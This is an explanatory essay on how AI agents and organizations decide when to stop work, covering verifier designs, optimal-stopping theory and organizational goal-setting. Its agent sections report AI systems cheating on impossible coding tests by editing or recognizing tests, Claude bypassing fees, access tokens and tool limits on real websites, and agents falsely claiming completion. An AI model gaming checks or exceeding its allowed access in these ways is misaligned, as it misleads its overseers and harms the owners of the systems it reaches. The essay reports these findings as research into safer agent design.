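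Another runtime had no markers and handed control back to the user whenever the model replied without requesting a tool. The models then finished 53.8 percent of the tasks. Nearly all the remaining runs, 45.5 percent of the total, stalled because the model sent a message instead of continuing the task, and the user had nothing to add. The two runtimes also gave the models different instructions, which may explain part of the 13-point difference. In both, false claims of completion caused far fewer failures than replies that the runtime treated as a reason to stop or wait.

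### Failing to stop

The opposite error, failing to stop, can run up a large bill. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 publicly available projects for agents that could continue forever. Their scanner traces every path that leads back to another model or tool call and checks whether a firm limit covers it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a firm limit, because the model may never produce that output.

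The scanner flagged 74 cases, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects (about 0.7 percent of the total). In one project, the program asks a model for a plan, rejects any plan it can't read and asks again, with no maximum number of attempts. A limit can also be in the wrong place. If an agent is limited to 10 turns but an outer program restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer, that limit doesn't stop the restarts.

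The 0.7 percent is the share of projects whose code permits an endless loop, and most runs of those projects probably end normally. The scan also can't detect an agent that repeats useless work within a high turn limit. An agent that completes its task on turn 20 but has a limit of 500 could waste another 480 turns without being counted.

### Separating the worker from the verifier

A common remedy is to let something other than the working model decide when the work is done. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework". VentureBeat describes a coding agent that seemed to have moved a program to a new system, but days later people found that several pieces had never been compiled.

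*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a strict form of this separation, called evidence-carrying termination. The agent can propose to stop, but an ordinary program with no language model in it decides whether to accept the proposal. Suppose a manager asks an agent for the combined March revenue of two shops, one in Lyon and one in Nantes, and for the difference between their revenues.

The process starts with a task contract, which the agent doesn't write. The contract lists the required answers (here, a total and a difference), the calculations allowed for each, and the scope of the evidence (these two shops, in March).

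Each time the agent uses a tool, the runtime adds a receipt to an evidence record. The receipt lists the value returned, what the value covers and whether the call succeeded. One receipt might list €42,000 for Lyon in March and another €35,000 for Nantes.

To stop, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer, the certificate gives the value, the supporting receipts and the calculation that connects them. For the total of €77,000, it lists both receipts and their addition. The certificate also includes codes computed from the task description and the evidence record. If either one changes, its code no longer matches, so an agent can't reuse a certificate from another task.

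The verifier then checks the certificate against the contract and the record, and reruns each calculation. It would reject the certificate if the agent had left out the difference, used April's figure for Nantes or written €78,000 as the total. If the verifier rejects the certificate, the agent gets a list of reasons and goes back to work. The run counts as complete only if every check passes.

Liu compared this design with a controller based on an existing agent program, whose critic has shortcuts that approve completion easily. The main test ran 22 invented data tasks three times each, starting with incomplete evidence. The controller stopped before the evidence supported completion in 40 of these 66 runs, while evidence-carrying termination never did. Both correctly accepted all 66 runs that started with complete evidence.

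A language model that read the full record caught early stops better than the controller did, with 18 unsupported stops in 66. But it also rejected 21 of the 66 runs that were already complete.

Preventing a false finish doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. Over all 132 runs, Liu's design reached a supported answer 97 times and the controller 92 times, so most of the runs that the controller would have ended wrongly ended with no accepted answer. That is still better for a manager who would rather have no figure than a wrong one. Liu's design cost about a quarter of a cent more per run and added an average of 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and 2.3 seconds.

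The perfect score is partly due to how the verifier was tested. In an earlier experiment, Liu's verifier accepted none of 288 deliberately faulty runs, but the faults closely matched the things it was built to check. The main test added three new kinds of fault, and the verifier caught those too, but they appeared in only 18 runs. All the tasks had answers that a program could look up or calculate, so the results provide little evidence about work such as writing a persuasive report.

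A certificate also shows only that the record supports the answer. If the Lyon shop never entered its cash sales, the verifier will approve a total that is too low. It will also approve a wrong total if whoever wrote the contract forgot about refunds, because a contract, like any specification, can miss what the client wanted. Liu says explicitly that the design doesn't establish truth or safety.

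### Claude Code's goal evaluator

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, separates the two roles more loosely. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the /goal command, which lets a user set a condition such as "all tests in this folder pass". Claude starts working, and after each turn a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". After a "not yet met", Claude receives the reason and takes another turn.

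This evaluator is much more flexible than Liu's verifier, because the user can write the condition in ordinary language and doesn't need a list of permitted calculations. But its verdict is still a model's judgment, and it can't run a command or open a file. It can read the results of tests Claude has run in the conversation, but if Claude runs only half the tests, the evaluator has to detect that the rest are missing. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how Claude should prove success and what it must leave unchanged, such as other test files. Users who want a firmer check can have a script decide instead.

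Even a limit on turns can depend on the evaluator. A user sets one by adding words such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude then reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached it. Semantic Kernel's limit, by contrast, is a counter in the program. Claude Code does have some firm stops, such as when the user's credit runs out or when Claude replies several times in a row without using a tool.

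OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command of the same name. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends the command for work with a "verifiable stopping condition", such as a large code migration. Brownell likewise thinks the method suits migrations and broken test suites, but would leave the decision to a person when the work needs taste or judgment.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

All these methods must handle tasks that are impossible to finish. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that the same calculation has to give both 4 and 5. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them, so the pass rate measures how often agents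 cheat.

The agents had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. On the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the tasks with contradictory tests. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

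The agents had instructions to stop, but the loop gave them no way to do so. When an agent's solution failed, the program returned the failed tests and asked for another attempt, up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues then added an exit: an agent could end the run at once by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. The cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, another OpenAI model. The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It did fairly little harm on ordinary, solvable tasks.

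Later benchmarks extend the idea beyond programming tests. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gives agents tasks for which they lack a necessary capability. The agents often continued anyway, and running until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers eight situations in which an agent should refuse, ask for clarification or hold back a critical action. This is harder than declining to answer a question, because an agent may discover the problem only after it has started using tools, and by then it may have done something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* also tests whether agents act when they should, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

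Agents also meet such obstacles outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In some of these cases, Claude bypassed a fee or access-token requirement to reach data, or bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

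Anthropic published a collection of cases without a rate, so the report doesn't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction. It does show why a bounded task needs more than a clear goal. Claude treated the restrictions, which in Drexler's terms were limits on the scope of action, as obstacles to the result.

### Why "infeasible" and "needs a human" have to be permitted endings

Suppose an agent has to download a report, but the website charges a fee that nobody has authorized. If the runtime accepts only success as an ending, the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out, falsely claim to have the report, or find a way around the fee. Training can make this worse if developers give 1 point for a pass and 0 for everything else, because an honest account of the problem then scores the same as a failed attempt to cheat and less than a successful one.

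The runtime therefore needs at least two other endings. "Infeasible" means no permitted action can complete the task. "Needs a human" means the agent could continue if somebody supplied a decision, information or permission, such as approval to pay the fee. Neither should count as success, and the runtime should give a reason for each so that the client can change the task or give it to someone else. Claude Code does this with its "impossible" verdict, which ends the run and records the goal as failed, with the evaluator's explanation.

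"Infeasible" is the harder claim to justify, because failed attempts alone can't establish it. Liu therefore treats "stuck" as a separate decision, with its own check for whether a way forward remains. In the experiment with faulty runs, the existing critic declared 36 of the 288 runs stuck when the agent should have continued. "Needs a human" is a more modest claim, since the agent only has to identify what it lacks.

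Agents can also ask for help too readily. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, many of the stalled runs ended with a model waiting for a user who had nothing to add. Clients can prevent some of this by saying in advance what an agent may assume. Wang and colleagues also tried a runtime that independently checked the state of the task and prompted the model to continue if steps remained. The models completed 40.8 percent of the tasks with this runtime, and 81.1 percent when the prompt also allowed default values for missing details.

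## When should work stop if the task has no natural end?

A delivery company can always look for a shorter route, and an editor can always revise a report once more. Such work has no natural end, so somebody has to decide when continuing is no longer worth the effort.

### Fixed budgets

The simplest method is to set a budget and stop when it runs out. An editor might allow three rounds of revision, or a company might give an AI agent 100,000 tokens. If a program enforces the limit, the work will end, and the client knows the maximum cost in advance. But the result may still be poor if a report needed five rounds of revision and got three, and the extra rounds are wasted if the first draft was already good.

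The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends setting a success criterion and limits on time and tokens before a long-running agent starts. The budget also has to cover any work the agent delegates. If an agent with 100,000 tokens starts ten others with the same allowance each, together they can use 1.1 million. AWS advises passing the first agent's remaining budget down to the agents it starts, which keeps the total within 100,000 only if the ten share it.

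AWS also recommends pausing at set points, such as after planning, to decide whether to continue, change or end the work. That decision requires a stopping rule based on whether the expected gain from more work justifies the resources it would use.

### Answers that improve with time

Stopping is easier if a usable result is always available. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive irregularly, so the time available for each one varies. A program that needs four seconds to identify an object is useless when the robot has only three.

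Dean and Boddy proposed using anytime algorithms, a term they coined. A user can interrupt such an algorithm at any moment and get an answer, and the answers improve predictably with time. The algorithm's performance profile is a graph of expected quality against running time. In many profiles, the improvement slows over time, so a robot with several objects to identify should work on whichever answer is improving fastest.

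An anytime algorithm allows interruption but doesn't determine when to interrupt. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, combine its profile with the value of a good answer and the cost of time:

$$U(q,t) = U_I(q) - U_C(t)$$

Here $U_I(q)$ is the value of an answer of quality $q$, and $U_C(t)$ is the cost of spending time $t$ on it. Suppose a delivery company loses €10 for every hour its vans wait for a route.

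| Hours of planning | Expected savings from the best route so far | Savings minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60 | €50 |
| 2 | €85 | €65 |
| 3 | €97 | €67 |
| 4 | €102 | €62 |

The company should plan for three hours, because the fourth hour costs €10 and adds only €5. If progress varies from day to day, the company does better to check the route every hour and continue only while it expects the next hour to add more than €10. The same comparison determines whether a system that has already reached a definite goal should check its work again.

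Hansen and Zilberstein prove that looking only one step ahead to decide whether to stop is optimal under two conditions. Checking whether the next step is worthwhile must take negligible time, and once a step isn't worth the time it takes, no later step can be worthwhile either. The second condition holds if the gains keep shrinking and the penalty for each additional unit of time never falls.

Looking only one hour ahead fails if progress is flat for a while and then jumps. Suppose the current route saves €60. Another hour of work would raise that to only €61, but the hour after that would have an 80 percent chance of adding €40. A company that considers only the next hour sees a gain of €1 for a cost of €10 and stops.

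Hansen and Zilberstein correct this with dynamic programming, which works backward from the last possible step. From the €61 route, a further hour has an expected gain of €32 and costs €10, so reaching that point is worth $61 + 22 = 83$ euros. It costs €10 to get there, which leaves €73, more than the €60 in hand. The company should therefore continue. In general, the value of being at quality $q$ at time $t$ is

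$$V(q,t) = \max\{\,U(q,t),\ \mathbb{E}[V(q', t+1) \mid q]\,\}$$

where $q'$ is the quality after one more step. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing and deciding well from then on. A fuller version of the method also sets how often to check, since checking has a cost of its own.

The correction works only if the profile already contains the later jump. Developers build profiles from records of earlier runs. A single overall score isn't enough because, according to *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), an algorithm that improves quickly and then stagnates can get the same score as one that starts slowly and keeps improving. It can also be hard to tell how good the current answer is. A 250-kilometer route may be the shortest possible for one day's deliveries and twice as long as necessary for another's.

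### Choosing what to try next

Continuing often means trying something different, such as another supplier or another technology. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best order for trying the alternatives and a rule for when to stop. In Weitzman's model, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing an unknown payoff. She knows how likely each possible payoff is, but she has to pay to open a box and see what it contains. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best payoff she finds.

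Weitzman gives each box a reservation value $z$, which solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)]$$

where $c$ is the cost of opening the box and $X$ is its payoff. The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the payoff exceeds $z$. If Pandora already had a payoff of exactly $z$, opening the box would on average gain her just what it cost.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 |
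| Payoff | 10 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 20 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected net gain if tried alone | 4 | 2 |
| Equation for $z$ | $1 = 0.5(10 - z)$ | $2 = 0.2(20 - z)$ |
| Reservation value $z$ | 8 | 10 |

Pandora should try the remaining option with the highest $z$, and stop when her best result so far is at least as good as every remaining $z$. She therefore tries B first, although A has twice the expected net gain.

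If she starts with B, she pays 2. One time in five she gets 20 and stops, because 20 is more than A's reservation value of 8. Otherwise she tries A, which is worth 4 on average. Her expected total is $-2 + 0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$. If she starts with A, she pays 1. Half the time she gets 10, which equals B's reservation value, so trying B as well would add nothing on average. The other half of the time she gets nothing and tries B, which is worth 2 on average. Her expected total is then $-1 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.0$.

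B goes first because a failure costs only 2 and leaves A available, while a success ends the search with a large payoff. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". The severity of the bad outcomes doesn't affect the order, because the searcher can choose another option instead.

If Pandora has the budget to open only one box, this advice reverses, and she should choose A for an expected gain of 4 instead of 2. Weitzman also assumes that opening one box provides no information about the others. This is seldom true of research, where one failed experiment often makes similar ones less promising. He thought that something like his rule should still be part of any good search. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later proved that reservation values remain optimal for many searchers who learn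 about the payoffs as they go.

Computer scientists now apply the rule to language models. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), each box is an AI model that might answer a request. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), each box is another attempt by the same model, so all the boxes have the same $z$ and the program generates answers until one scores at least $z$.

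### When there is enough evidence

Sometimes the purpose of continuing is to gather evidence, for example about whether a search tool has broken. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for deciding between two hypotheses while the evidence is still arriving. After each result, the investigator updates the ratio

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}$$

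Each factor is the probability of result $x_i$ if $H_1$ is true, divided by its probability if $H_0$ is true. The investigator accepts $H_1$ when the product of these factors reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts $H_0$ when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise collects another result. $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing $H_1$, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing $H_0$.

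Suppose a broken search tool ($H_1$) returns a useless result 98 percent of the time and a working one ($H_0$) does so half the time. Each useless result multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. With both error rates at 5 percent, the lower limit is 0.053 and the upper limit is 19. Four useless results in a row bring the ratio to 14.8 and a fifth brings it to 28.9, above the upper limit, so the investigator concludes that the tool is broken. If the first result is useful, the ratio drops to 0.04, below the lower limit, and the investigator concludes that the tool works.

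If the results are independent and one of the hypotheses is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average. But there is no maximum number, so a practical version also needs a limit. Evidence that is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, such as a quiet month on a network, barely changes the ratio.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents abandon a broken tool. The agents had up to eight actions to answer each question, using a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one at that point. When the program forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

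The problem remained when the agents were told their budget. The smaller models typically answered on the last action allowed. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, those models waited until the sixteenth to answer but didn't get more answers right. A known deadline can also distort an agent's choices just before it arrives.

Zhang and colleagues let the program decide when the agent should stop. After five useless results in a row, the program allowed the agent only to give its final answer. This raised the success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Putting the same rule in the prompt worked less well, because the models followed it only partly or not at all. The researchers chose the threshold of five for tools that recovered after at most three failures. If a tool takes longer to recover, the agent may have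 to give up just before the tool starts working again.

### Aspiration levels

Wald's test and Weitzman's rule both require probabilities that a searcher may not have. Satisficing needs only what Herbert Simon called an aspiration level, the standard that an option has to reach. The level rises if good options prove easy to find and falls if they prove hard to find.

A charity looking for an office might refuse to pay more than €2,000 a month, then raise its limit by €100 after every ten unsuccessful viewings. It will find something once the limit reaches the going rent, without having to estimate how rents are distributed. But it can't know whether €100 is the right step. It will overpay if it raises the limit too quickly and spend months on viewings if it raises it too slowly.

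Weitzman's reservation value is in effect an aspiration level calculated from known odds. It also falls during a search, because the searcher tries the most promising options first.

### Stopping when revisions change nothing

AI agents often improve a text in a loop. One model writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the first revises it. Most developers end the loop after a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, instead tried stopping when revision no longer made a difference. From the second draft on, the program halts if any of these holds:

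- The critic has approved the work.
- The meaning has barely changed in two successive revisions.
- The latest revision hasn't raised the draft's quality score.
- The loop has reached six rounds.

To measure a change in meaning, the program converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between successive drafts is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

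where $e_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$. A distance below 0.06 counts as barely changed. In one run, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the program stopped after the fourth draft.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but the proof depends only on the six-round limit, which is an ordinary fixed budget. The other conditions can only make it end sooner. These are the results on 60 test questions:

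| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6 | – | 0.670 |
| Meaning stops changing, or six rounds | 3.92 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | 129% more | 0.666 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | 170% more | 0.785 |

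Stopping once revisions no longer changed the draft's meaning saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved even more at about the same quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the semantic rule is better than a well-chosen limit on rounds. Using all four stopping conditions together ended runs earlier but took more than twice as many tokens as the full six rounds, because another model had to score every draft. When the critic's approval was the only way to stop early, every run lasted six rounds.

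The first draft scored best of the practical choices, perhaps because the questions had short answers that left little to improve. Longer writing might benefit more from revision. Shrivastava treats the gap between 0.670 and 0.785 as evidence that the real difficulty is finding the best draft. Some of that gap is probably noise, since a small language model assigned the scores, and picking the highest of several noisy scores favors drafts that the model happened to overrate.

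### Can agents judge how much work remains?

Some developers keep agents informed of how much of their budget they have used. The program in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) sends an agent an update each time it uses another tenth of its budget, and at nine-tenths sends an instruction to finish with the best answer it has. The agent can use these updates well only if it can estimate how much of the budget the rest of the task will use.

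*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models on four kinds of task, including fixing software and managing a warehouse. The researchers replayed completed runs and, after every turn, asked the model to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the resources they needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

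Even though these warnings came late, ending a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most tokens but had the most false alarms, wrongly labeling the task impossible in 6.6 percent of its estimates during runs that succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 would have saved 28 percent of the tokens, with a false alarm rate of 2.2 percent. Which of the two is better depends on how much a success is worth compared with the tokens. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for an estimate on every turn.

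Training helped one small model much more with recognizing impossible tasks than with predicting costs. On a box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at telling feasible runs from impossible ones rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Even after further training, only 47 percent of the cost ranges it predicted contained the actual cost.

### Rare, large discoveries

All these rules depend on an estimate of what more work would yield, even if it is only a guess used to set a budget. Past runs can provide a good estimate for planning delivery routes, but they are a poor guide to work that usually produces nothing and occasionally produces something very valuable.

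Suppose a research project costs €15,000 and a success is worth €1 million. On average, the project gains €5,000 if the chance of success is 2 percent and loses €5,000 if it is 1 percent. A funder who looks up 50 similar projects may find that all of them failed. That would happen 36 percent of the time if the true chance were 2 percent and 61 percent of the time if it were 1 percent, so the record is only weak evidence for deciding whether to fund another.

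Weitzman's advice to try long shots early is sensitive to the same uncertainty. Halving option B's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers its reservation value from 10 to 0, while halving option A's chance lowers its reservation value only from 8 to 6.

An error in the estimate can make a search last too long or end too soon. A searcher with unlimited attempts at option B, who trusts the stated odds, calculates the same $z$ of 10 after every failure, so if B can't succeed, the search never ends. A searcher who stops after a run of failures or a lack of progress avoids this, but will also abandon work that was about to succeed. No rule removes the problem entirely. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N* notes that when nothing is known about the payoffs, no single policy is guaranteed to come within a fixed distance of the best possible result.

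A funder can still decide how much it is willing to lose, which is a good reason to give speculative work a fixed budget. The size of that budget then depends on what the funder can afford rather than how close the work is to a discovery.

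## How do organizations turn standing missions into finite projects?

A budget limits what an organization can spend but doesn't specify what its staff should do. A health ministry, for example, has a yearly budget and a mission with no end, so its managers have to turn the mission into jobs that people can start, finish and check.

### Operational goals

James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), called a goal operational if people can test whether an action serves it. "See every patient within two weeks" is operational because a clinic manager can compare two staff rosters by how long patients would wait under each. "Promote the public welfare" is not operational because nobody can compare rosters by their effect on the public welfare, so it guides action only through subgoals, such as shorter waits, that people believe will contribute to it.

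The clinic can check its waiting times every week, but it can't easily check whether shortening them is the best use of its doctors, who might have done more good by vaccinating children. March and Simon thought that people who share an operational goal, meaning one they can measure progress against, can settle disagreements by analysis, for example by trying two staff rosters to see which shortens waits. When the goal is not operational, they tend to bargain instead. The subgoals of a standing mission may therefore depend partly on which departments bargain best.

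A subgoal also has to be achievable. The political scientist Edward Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* points out that limits on money, legal authority, time and skill restrict what a planner can do, sometimes so much that no available course of action would achieve the end.

### Four types of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs (what the staff do each day) and outcomes (what changes because of it).

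| Type of agency | Can managers observe outputs? | Can managers observe outcomes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety inspection |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrol |

A tax office can give a clerk a batch of returns, then check both how the clerk handled them and how much money came in. Its managers can therefore define a task by its result, much as a client does when ordering a translation. A safety inspector's manager can confirm that the inspector visited a factory and completed the checklist, but may never learn whether the visit prevented an injury, so the task has to specify the steps, like a contract for best efforts.

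In battle, a commander can't watch most of the soldiers but soon learns whether they hold the bridge. It makes sense for the commander to order the result and let the soldiers choose the method, with firm limits on the means because they may be unobserved. In peacetime the same army is a procedural agency, because officers can inspect every drill without knowing whether the drills would win a war.

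Police patrol is harder to check because a sergeant sees little of what officers do on the street and can't tell how much safer they have made the city. Neither a required result nor a required procedure therefore gives a reliable test. For AI agents, software could record everything they do. That would make their outputs observable, if somebody had time to read the records, but not their outcomes.

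Wilson later proposed a way to write tasks for the police. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993), he argued that the search for better measures was "doomed to failure" as long as it focused on statistics for whole cities or precincts. Murders and robberies rise and fall for many reasons besides policing. Arrest rates and response times are easier to attribute to the police but may be unrelated to public order.

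He recommended starting with a small area and a particular problem, such as a bar with frequent brawls or a landlord who lets drug dealers use a building. The police would measure conditions, try a remedy, and measure again. They could count calls for help from the address, hire a resident to count suspected dealers at set times, or survey a random sample of residents by telephone. "Stop the brawls at this bar by June" is an achievement goal, and when it ends, the local commander can choose another problem.

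Brawlers may move to another bar. Wilson acknowledged this, but said evidence on burglary, robbery and drug dealing suggested that usually much less than all of the crime moves. Comparing the bar before and after can still mislead, because it might have changed owners in the meantime, but such causes are easier to rule out for one address than for a city. Wilson expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to work this way, since it requires them to spend a lot of time observing and talking to residents.

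### Projects, quarterly objectives and end states

Business managers usually distinguish projects from operations. A project is temporary work that produces something particular, such as a new hospital wing, while operations, such as treating patients, continue indefinitely. The project team finishes by handing the wing over to the hospital's staff, and the sponsor who paid for it decides whether to commission another project. Finishing a project often adds to operations. The new wing, for example, will need nurses and repairs for decades.

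Operations need a different kind of end. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker popularized management by objectives, in which managers and their superiors agree on results to achieve within a set period. OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements* describes the usual hierarchy, with goals for the whole organization, then for each division, department and job. Managers must make sure that the lower goals combine to achieve the higher ones, but lower goals can easily conflict. For example, a sales department may meet its target by promising quick deliveries that the factory can't make because it has a target for cutting costs.

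Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel developed the method into objectives and key results, or OKRs, which Google adopted in 1999. The objective can be loose, such as "make the help desk reliable". The team judges whether it met the objective by its key results, such as answering 95 percent of requests within a day and halving the number of complaints by 30 June. Teams often set OKRs for a quarter. At the end, they score the results and, whether or not they succeeded, agree on the next set with their managers.

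The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hires program managers for limited terms, typically three to five years, to run programs with milestones. Anyone proposing a program has to answer a list of questions written by former director George Heilmeier, including how much the program will cost, how long it will take, and what midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked. DARPA can stop funding a team that misses a milestone.

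DARPA has no end date, and neither does its mission of creating and preventing technological surprises. A military service or a company may take over a successful result from one of its programs. Program managers will soon leave anyway, so extending an old program does little to protect their jobs. The next program usually comes from another manager's idea, which DARPA's leaders have to approve, whereas a grant to an individual scientist may let the scientist choose the next question.

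In US joint doctrine, the armed forces' shared guidance for planning, a military end state is the set of conditions that defines success for the commander. Termination criteria are the standards an operation must meet before it can end, and the president or the secretary of defense approves them. Commanders therefore plan how to reach an end that civilian leaders define, and civilian leaders also decide what to do afterwards.

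The Gulf War of 1991 shows how the wording of a goal affects whether it can be finished. President George H. W. Bush's directive listed four aims: to get Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, restore Kuwait's government, protect American lives and promote "the security and the stability of the Persian Gulf". Iraqi forces had left Kuwait by the end of February. Stability was a maintenance goal with no test for success, and American aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over Iraq until the invasion of 2003.

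### When the rules replace the purpose

People can follow a subgoal so faithfully that they defeat the mission it was meant to serve. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals in an essay included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An effective bureaucracy needs officials who reliably follow its rules, but these officials come to treat the rules as absolute instead of as means to a purpose. They then adapt badly to cases the rule-makers didn't foresee, so the discipline that makes the organization efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases.

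Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled under the American flag with Byrd's American expedition. The naturalization bureau said it couldn't treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil without intruding on questions of international law.

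The bureau's explanation was reasonable but incomplete, and a single case can't show how often rules defeat their purpose. Merton's account of the incentives is stronger evidence. Officials advance by seniority and earn pensions through long, orderly careers, so they have more to fear from breaking a rule than from failing an unusual applicant. Displacement doesn't require a target, so nobody had to reward the bureau for refusing a certain number of pilots.

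### An organization that outlived its goal

Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It backed national trials of Jonas Salk's vaccine, and the 1955 results showed that the vaccine worked. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, the foundation then had to choose between closing and finding a new agenda. It first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, but recovered after concentrating on birth defects. The organization, now called March of Dimes, dates the change of mission to 1958.

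*Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) uses the foundation's archives and other records to describe its move from polio to birth defects. By 1954 the foundation was portraying polio as nearly defeated, and contributions started to fall before the final trial results. The new target was much harder to reach because "birth defects" covered a wide range of conditions with different causes. Dron observes that this difficulty "ensured long-term program viability".

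The sociologist David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers in the 1950s, called such a change the succession of goals. It differs from Merton's displacement because the foundation had achieved its original purpose before adopting another. The later goal may have been worth pursuing. March of Dimes' *History* credits the organization with work on folic acid, newborn screening and surfactant therapy, which helps premature babies breathe. But the people choosing between closing the foundation and adopting a new mission had reasons to prefer a new mission regardless of its merits.

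A founder can decide in advance when an organization will close. Julius Rosenwald, who gave much of his fortune to build schools for Black children in the American South, required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948 with plenty left to do. His rule set an end without a success criterion, and it worked because nobody had to judge whether the work was finished.

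### The side effects of targets

People can also meet numerical targets in ways that harm the organization. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) collects examples. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker Miniscribe sent customers bricks to meet shipping targets. Ford wanted a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" by 1970, and managers approved safety checks that nobody had performed on the Pinto, which could catch fire in a collision.

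Ordóñez and colleagues chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The experiments they cite are better evidence that targets contributed to the failures. In one, Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a college brochure paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and obvious errors of content. Students with a specific goal to correct one kind of error were less likely to correct both than students who were trying to do their best, although the specific goal was easier to check.

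In another experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their performance, especially when they had just missed the goal. This happened even when no money depended on the goal. A manager who sees many results barely above a target therefore has reason to check them.

Short deadlines can also shift effort away from work whose benefits come later. Companies that frequently issued quarterly earnings reports met analysts' expectations more often than other companies but invested less in research and development. The reports may not have caused the lower investment, because companies with little promising research may also be the most eager to publicize their quarterly earnings.

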